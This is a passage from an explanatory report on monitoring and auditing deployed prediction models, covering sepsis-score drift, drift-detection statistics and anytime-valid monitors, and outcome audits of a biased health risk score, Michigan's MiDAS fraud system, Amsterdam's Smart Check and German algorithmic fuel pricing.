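Those results describe the first version. Epic released a second in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

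This is an improvement, but staff would still need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold that works at one hospital may work poorly at another. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

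### Inputs, predictions and outcomes

A hospital can monitor a risk model for changes in the patient data that go in (input drift), the scores that come out (prediction drift), and how well the scores match what later happens to patients (accuracy drift). Input drift and prediction drift can be seen immediately. Accuracy drift takes longer to see because the hospital has to wait for patient outcomes, but it is the most closely related to harm.

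Changes in a model's inputs and losses in its accuracy can occur separately. Finlayson and colleagues describe software updates that alter the definition of a variable, which shows up first in the inputs. They also mention statins, which lower cholesterol and made older models of heart disease inaccurate. Two patients with identical measurements, one treated before statins were introduced and one after, have different risks, so the inputs and scores could look normal while the predictions became wrong. When a hospital takes over a rural clinic, its model's inputs may change a great deal while the model works as well as before.

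Accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known. If a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, its predictions for those still alive can't be checked until the 30 days are over. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier measure, such as how well the same scores predict survival to day five. This shortens the detection delay but could miss a change that affects only later deaths.

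Doctors' responses to the model cause a harder problem, because successful treatment makes correct alerts look wrong. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, 100 of them correctly. Half of its alerts are right, and its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 67%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 60 of the 100 deteriorations. The records now show that only 40 of the 200 flagged patients deteriorated, so the share of correct alerts appears to be 20%. Sensitivity appears to be 40 out of 90, or 44%. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the 60 patients helped by treatment would count as patients who had never been at risk.

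Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it was, and the share of correct alerts about 65% lower. Their correction for the latter is

true share = observed share − *CE*/*P*(*A*),

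where *P*(*A*) is the proportion of patients flagged and *CE* is the change that the model caused in the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the example *CE* is −0.06 and *P*(*A*) is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.3 to the observed 0.2 and recovers the true 50%.

*CE* is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Ansari and colleagues derive it from the treatment's effect on patients treated before and after the model was introduced. This requires data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it cannot be applied directly to a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure the model's accuracy on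 that group, but this may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the model.

The distortion does not affect the deterioration rate among unflagged patients. In the example, 50 of these 800 patients deteriorated, and treating the flagged patients does not change that number, provided that the model affects care only through its alerts. A rise in this rate would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the model had got worse, because the patients might be sicker.

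Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 sepsis validation counted a case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, so a flagged patient could be recorded as having sepsis because of the alert. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after the new version arrived. The check is only partly reassuring, because the old version was already issuing alerts in the historical period.

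### Chest X-rays that changed while accuracy held steady

If accuracy measurements arrive late and are unreliable, monitoring the inputs becomes more attractive. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 emerged. A neural network checked each image for 14 conditions. Its AUROC, averaged over the 14, hardly changed during the first wave. A drift test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

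The test reduced each image to a short list of numbers and added the network's own predictions. It then compared recent images with older ones using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which roughly measures whether images resemble others from their own period more than images from the other period. A test on the predictions alone was nearly as sensitive, and predictions are much easier to store and compare than images.

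When a drift detector raises an alarm but accuracy has not moved, the model may have coped with the new patients, and the alarm would then be false as far as harm is concerned. Or the accuracy figure may be too coarse to show the harm. Kore and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the figures for individual conditions moved more. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every patient's score rose by ten points, even though a hospital with a fixed threshold would get many more alerts.

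The drift test can also miss changes in the patient population. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect a shift towards patients over 65 until the increase reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With 500 images, the test missed even the largest simulated increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it detected the increase only when it reached 40%. A large radiology provider might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

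Kore and colleagues recommend labeling a fresh sample and measuring accuracy again when a drift alarm goes off. This is sensible because it reserves the laborious work for periods when something has changed. How much labeling this requires then depends on how often the detector raises false alarms.

### Five drift detectors over 30 simulated days

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested drift detectors on Adult Income, a standard public dataset of about 30,000 people described by 14 features. The first experiment simulated 30 days, each with a random batch from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. In the second, people's ages drifted upwards over ten days by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. Singh ran every setting five times and averaged the results.

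The population stability index, common in credit scoring, divides a feature into ten bins and compares the share of people in each. If a bin holds a share *e*_i of the reference data and *a*_i of today's batch, the index is

PSI = Σ (*a*_i − *e*_i) ln(*a*_i/*e*_i),

and the customary alarm threshold is 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a feature. Maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell today's batch from the reference data and raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6.

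| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift | Days to first detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
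| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | Never |

The stability index raised a false alarm every day with daily batches of 50 people, on 29 days with batches of 100 and on 12 with batches of 150. It raised none with batches of 300 or more. Small batches cause false alarms because, when nothing has changed, sampling noise still gives an average index of about (10 − 1)/*n* for a batch of *n* people. At 50 people that is 0.18 per feature, just below the threshold, so with 14 features at least one will nearly always exceed it. At 200 people the average is 0.045. The same approximation predicts alarms on about a fifth of days with batches of 100, far fewer than Singh found, so something else, plausibly rare categories, must have added noise.

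Maximum mean discrepancy, by contrast, gave almost no false alarms but detected nothing, even when the average age had risen by 20 years. A change in one feature out of 14 makes little difference to a statistic that combines them all. Singh blames the default settings, and better ones might have helped.

The other results need more caution. Singh used one dataset, shifted one feature, and drew batches at random from a fixed table, so the batches don't reflect changes over time such as weekends or influenza seasons. The paper also says that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, greatly reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. Its tables do not support this. The corrected and uncorrected figures are identical for all three detectors at every batch size from 50 to 500, and the tables give no detection rates for the corrected versions.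 The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.05/14 ≈ 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

The uncorrected false alarm counts are also suspiciously low. One test a day at a 5% threshold should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 tests a day should give many more, but Singh's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged 0.4 or fewer. Tied values in categorical features make this test less likely to raise an alarm, which may account for part of the difference. Both versions may also have run with the same strict threshold. The finding about the stability index holds despite these problems because the effect is large and close to what theory predicts. The ranking of the other detectors is provisional at best.

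### Why a 5% test does not stay at 5%

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If a hospital tests 14 independent features daily, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, which comes to about 187 days a year. Real features are usually correlated, as pulse and temperature are, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still too high for anyone to investigate every alarm.

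The Bonferroni threshold of 0.0036 brings the daily chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. It corrects for the number of features but not the number of days, so false alarms still occur on around 18 days each year. To keep the chance at 5% for a whole year, each test would need a threshold of about 0.00001 and would then detect only very large shifts. The hospital would also have to decide in advance how long to monitor, because the guarantee would end with the year.

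With a control chart, repeated checks will eventually produce false alarms, and the user sets the average time between them. Anytime-valid tests give a stronger guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone looks at the result.

The method treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each observation, it places a bet that would not be profitable on average if the claim were true. The payoff then multiplies its wealth. If the claim is true, the wealth does not tend to grow. If the wealth becomes large, the claim is probably false.

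Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this exact. If nothing has changed, then for any level *c*,

P(wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*.

An alarm set to go off when the wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. If that chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, making a profit from bets that are not supposed to allow one.

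Suppose that normally no more than 10% of newly admitted patients trigger a sepsis alert. The monitor doubles its wealth for each patient who triggers one and multiplies it by 0.889 for each patient who doesn't. The average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889 = 1 at a rate of 10% and less at lower rates, so the bet is fair. If the rate rises to 21%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.0525 per patient on average. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes around 57 patients.

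A hospital can run 14 such monitors, each starting with a wealth of 1, and raise an alarm when their average wealth reaches 20. The average also obeys Ville's inequality, even when the features are correlated. If only one feature has changed, its monitor's wealth must reach about 280 instead of 20, but this takes less than twice as long because the wealth grows exponentially.

### Choosing the bet

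The guarantee against false alarms holds for any fair bet, but how quickly the monitor detects a change depends heavily on which bet it places. Because the payoffs multiply, the wealth from the sepsis bet shrinks in the long run unless the alert rate exceeds about 14.5%, so the monitor might never detect a rise from 9% to 14%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the initial wealth among 300 different bets. The bets that suit the actual change grow quickly and soon make up most of the total, so nobody needs to know the right one in advance. Like the sepsis monitor, the paper's monitors test a claim about a range of probabilities, which allows for harmless variation.

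They tested the monitors on simulated systems, including a robot-like agent that walks along a line while an unexpected wind pushes it to the right. In each of the 148 cases where the system matched its description, fewer than 5% of runs raised a false alarm. For the cases with a real mismatch, they compared the monitors only on runs in which an ideal monitor, given the true probabilities, raised an alarm. The mixture of bets missed the mismatch in 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier kinds of monitor.

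The information available to the monitor mattered even more. In the wind example, a mixture that used the agent's position raised the alarm after about 350 steps. A monitor that learned separately about every position and move took about 2,100, because it had to detect the same wind again in each place. A hospital might similarly detect a change sooner by pooling evidence across wards than by testing each ward separately, although this is an extrapolation because the experiments included no patients.

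After a long healthy period, the monitor takes longer to detect a change, which a worked example starting at 1 doesn't show. If 9% of patients trigger an alert, as before the pandemic, the wealth from the sepsis bet shrinks in the long run by about 4% per patient. After 1,000 patients at that rate almost nothing is left, and a jump to 21% would then take about 910 patients to detect instead of 57. The hospital can avoid this by restarting the monitor every month. It then loses the lifetime guarantee, but the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% each month, so false alarms would be at least 20 months apart on average. Monthly restarts are probably the better choice for a hospital.

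### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

Even a detector with no statistical false alarms can waste people's time by reporting changes that do not matter. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful ones. It first measures how strange each new case is, for instance by the difference between the predicted and actual outcome. It then calculates a *p*-value, the fraction of comparison cases that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

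The monitor bets on the next *p*-value with the payoff

*h*(*p*) = 1 + ε(*p* − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 it bets that strange cases are becoming more common. A *p*-value of 0.04 then multiplies the wealth by 1.46, and a value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. With ε = 0 it sits out the round, which helps to preserve wealth while nothing is happening.

WATCH allows for mild shifts by giving more weight to comparison cases that resemble the new patients. A second monitor, which uses only the inputs, signals when this adjustment should begin. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the system with simulated sepsis patients described only by age. When the patients became somewhat younger, WATCH adapted without an alarm. It raised an alarm when they became much older than those in the training data, because it had too few similar cases for comparison. It also raised an alarm when the risk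 at a given age changed, as it might if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children. In that simulation the input monitor did not signal, which suggested that the disease had changed rather than the patients.

That diagnosis would help a hospital, because the two problems need different remedies. However, WATCH calculates strangeness from actual outcomes, so like any other measure of accuracy, it is delayed and can be distorted by treatment. Its theory also depends on an assumption that earlier versions of the paper omitted by mistake. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experimental results are unaffected.

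The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to ask how the makers and users of medical AI handle these problems. On 30 September 2025 it requested public comment, by 1 December, on ways to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. The request does not oblige manufacturers to monitor their devices, but it sought comment on "identifying and managing performance drift, such as detecting changes in input and output" (quoted in Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says the request presents systematic monitoring as increasingly relevant throughout a device's life.

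## Outcome audits and the health risk score that under-served Black patients

Monitoring for performance drift usually compares a model's predictions with the target its developers chose. If they chose a poor target, the model can keep predicting it accurately for years while doing harm. An outcome audit can find this kind of harm.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted each patient's medical costs, and did so well for both groups. But Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their costs, and therefore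 their scores, were lower.

The audit covered scores from 2013 to 2015, and the score was still in use across the country when the study appeared in October 2019. The bias therefore probably lasted at least six years. Health systems and insurers in the United States apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. Patients had little chance of noticing the problem because it wasn't visible in any single decision and because no patient learned that a healthier person had taken their place.

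### How the audit worked

An auditor starts by choosing an outcome the system was meant to improve, which may differ from the quantity the model predicts. Care management exists to help people with complex health needs, so Obermeyer and colleagues measured health, using each patient's number of active chronic conditions and test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital.

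The next step is to compare the outcome across groups at equal scores. If *H* is a patient's health and *R* is the risk score, an unbiased score satisfies

E[*H* | *R*, Black] = E[*H* | *R*, white]

at every value of *R*, where E means the average. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%.

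To see how many places in the programme this gap represented, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is a benchmark calculated with hindsight, because the swaps use illnesses that patients turned out to have. A better model would raise the share by less, because it would have to predict those illnesses.

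The auditor then tests other explanations. Black patients had worse test results at equal scores, such as systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher, so the disparity was not just a result of counting conditions without measuring their severity. Separate checks ruled out a large distortion from the programme improving the health of the people it enrolled. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile before enrolment, but they corrected the score only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

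The last step is to trace the gap to a design choice, which here was using cost as the model's target. Race was not an input, so removing it could not have helped. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and still cost $1,144 less when the researchers matched the specific illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

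### Why accuracy monitoring could not find the bias

At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps of 3% and 4% are much smaller than the 26% gap in illness. Anyone who checked the model's accuracy by race would have concluded that it treated both groups about equally.

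Late outcome data often hampers accuracy monitoring, but neither faster data nor a better cost model would have helped here. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and one will cost $10,000 next year while the other, who gets less care, will cost $8,199. A perfect cost model would rank the second patient lower. The manufacturer's choice to predict costs was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

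Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction target by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
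| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected for the programme. That group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of the illness that the programme was meant to manage.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This change improved the ranking of past patients, but the study does not report whether a revised score later got more Black patients into care.

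More recent work suggests that finding a bad target may not require millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied the AEquity method to the same problem with 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and reported that it could identify the least biased of the three targets. But the method can only compare outcomes that somebody has already recorded, so an auditor still has to think of measuring health and obtain the health records.

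### When outcomes exist only for selected people

The hospital had health records for patients inside and outside the programme, but many organisations learn outcomes only for the people they select. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have missed a court date.

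Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and human loan officers approve 600. A proposed AI system would have approved 650, of whom the officers approved 550 and refused 100. If 44 of the 550 defaulted, the AI system's default rate lies between 44 in 650 (7%) and 144 in 650 (22%), depending on how many of the other 100 would have defaulted. More records on approved borrowers would not narrow this range.

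D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives a general formula for the uncertainty when comparing the officers' mistakes with the AI system's. If a default costs 1 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs ℓ, the distance between the best and worst case for the AI system is

(1 + ℓ) × P(officers refuse and AI approves).

With ℓ = 1, this is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 mistakes per applicant. On the 100 disputed applicants, the AI system could have made between 100 fewer and 100 more mistakes than the officers.

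A randomised trial can show exactly how AI advice changes officers' mistakes. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns which cases officers decide with AI advice. The share of applicants who would default is then the same on average with and without advice, so the unknown part cancels out when researchers compare mistakes in the two groups. For an AI system that would decide alone, the trial only narrows the range of possible answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for getting an exact answer from existing records. The recorded data must account for why some outcomes are missing, and every type of person must have had some chance of selection. The first condition fails if a judge saw something relevant in court that nobody wrote down.

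An auditor of a lender such as Earnest would therefore know much more about the loans the lender made than about the people it refused. A lender could get the missing data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but some would default, which would hurt them as well as the lender.

### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), had the same gap in its data because nobody checked the people it cleared. But the people it wrongly accused could see the harm themselves. According to Government Technology, MiDAS decided fraud cases without human review between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015. Michigan Public (2015) reported that state officials thought the system was working well, saving money and rooting out fraud. A state fund that collected penalties and interest grew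 from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

The state later reviewed its fraud findings from this period, which involved 49,910 people. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator was also involved. Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) describes.

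In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Intent mattered because a fraud finding carried a penalty of 400% of the disputed sum, according to a document published by the Maryland General Assembly. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt.

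Many of the errors came from a rule that worked as the agency intended. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaging gives $462 a week, so the person appears to have worked during every week of the claim. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) attributes 72% of that year's reversals among cases with some staff involvement to this averaging.

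The accused people and their lawyers exposed the problem. Lawyers noticed a surge in appeals, and when they challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, was among the public critics by August 2015, when the agency stopped the automatic decisions. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General had found that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed the state to review the rest. The harm had lasted 22 months when the automatic decisions stopped. The state took two more years to finish its review, and a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people until January 2024.

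The agency could have acted sooner with a simple outcome audit of data it already had, tracking how many of its accusations survived an appeal. The exact percentage would have been unreliable, however, because only 4,955 of the 67,739 cases (7%) were resolved through appeals, and the Auditor General found that many people had never received notice of the accusation. People with strong cases may also have been more likely to appeal, which would help explain why the findings failed more often on appeal than in the later review. Even so, a survival rate of 8% should have prompted the agency to check a random sample of cases immediately.

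### Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Amsterdam, by contrast, looked for harm before its system was in full use. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve bank records and unannounced home visits, so a mistaken one can be distressing even if the person gets the benefit. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

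The result of an audit like this can depend on which definition of fairness it uses. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several definitions for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
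| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model cannot equalise all four. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

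The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged cases without any consequences for the applicants, and found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then changed the weights of the training examples to counteract this, and the gap almost disappeared.

The gap returned in the opposite direction when the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, but found the reversal harder to explain.

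In November 2023, the city announced that it would end the pilot, which had begun about five months earlier. By then it had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for outside advice. The harm was briefer than in Michigan because the city had decided in advance which errors to measure and had limited the pilot to a few months. However, the work went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city's bias analysis had not covered.

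### Small groups and gaps that arise by chance

Some of Amsterdam's gaps may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the pilot's 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a share 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 13. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of men and the share for women was again 22% higher, that would fall to about one time in 70. The city was probably right to stop anyway, because the model had also failed to reduce investigations.

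Small groups make this uncertainty much worse. An auditor needs about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful flags from 20% to 25%. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits in which 1,000 observations fall into 26 equal groups, or about 38 in each. At that size, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so an audit could easily miss a serious gap.

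Testing many groups produces false alarms for the same reason as testing many features for drift does. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Even if no group had a real disadvantage, 58 tests at the 5% level would give about three false alarms per audit.

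The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common and less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction, limits the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to fairness audits. For each group, the auditor calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. With *m* groups and a tolerated share *q* of false flags, the auditor finds the largest *k* for which

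*p*_(*k*) ≤ *kq*/*m*

and flags the *k* groups with the smallest values. For 58 groups and a tolerated share of 10%, the smallest value must be at most 0.0017 if only one group is to be flagged, but if ten groups are flagged, the tenth smallest can be as high as 0.017.

Cherian and Candès also limited the expected share of false flags to 10%, and flagged only groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels exceeded the average by more than five percentage points. A minimum gap is useful because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large dataset. The 10% limit seems acceptable for a first audit, since each flag leads to a closer look at one group, while a missed gap could continue for years.

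### Access to data and legal duties

Outside auditors can rarely do what Obermeyer and colleagues did, because they seldom have a system's inputs, its scores and people's later outcomes together. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Rotterdam, by contrast, said it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

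Some laws now require checks, though not necessarily of outcomes. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using AI to screen job applicants without a bias audit. The city's rules focus on how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can comply without checking whether the people it rejected would have done the job well. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for registering high-risk systems. Auditors can use a register to find out that a system exists, but the information can be out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. It still includes Amsterdam's claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

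## Market outcomes and the pricing software at German petrol stations

An auditor can use one organisation's records to find harm that its system causes alone, but not harm that arises only when many independent systems interact. The best evidence of this second kind of harm comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that stations that adopted the software increased their margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

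The margin, which is the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents per litre. An earlier draft of the study estimated that prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, where both stations in a two-station market adopted the pricing software. No single price was wrong, since €1.39 is as plausible as €1.35 for a litre of petrol. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand had broken competition law.

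### Working out which stations had adopted

No public record shows which stations use pricing software, and the vendors keep their customer lists secret. But German stations have had to report every price change since August 2013. The researchers used these reports to look for sudden changes in how each of 16,027 stations set its prices between 2016 and 2018.

Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, describe the journal version's method in a 2023 article with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The method uses four markers for each station: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. For each marker, a test splits the station's history at every possible week and calculates an F-statistic, which measures how much better separate models for the periods before and after the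 split fit the data than a single model. The week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for a break. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its markers had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

In a January 2021 draft that used three slightly different markers, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that 13,133 stations (82%) had a significant break in at least one marker, but only 3,323 (21%) had two breaks close together, so one marker would not have been enough.

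Some of those 3,323 are probably coincidences. If every station had one break in each of three markers, at unrelated random dates over the three years, about 15% would have two breaks within four weeks. The real number of coincidences should be lower, because not every station had a break in every marker. Over half of the adopters' breaks fell in the spring and summer of 2017, about three times the share that random dates would produce. This is good evidence that something changed in 2017, but prices alone cannot show that the change was due to software.

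A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since the summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations there adopted it widely. But the company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

### Comparing monopolies and duopolies

Pricing software might raise margins by weakening competition or by predicting demand better. If better prediction were the reason, a station with no competitors should benefit too. The researchers therefore compared different kinds of market, treating each postcode as one market. The table shows the January 2021 estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors.

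| Who adopted | Change in average margin, cents per litre | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no competitors | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| A station with competitors | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| One station out of two | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Both stations out of two | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. The effect is statistically significant only for stations with competitors, but the estimate for monopolies is so imprecise that the two effects could be equal. The contrast between two-station markets with one adopter and those with two is more convincing, although both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets.

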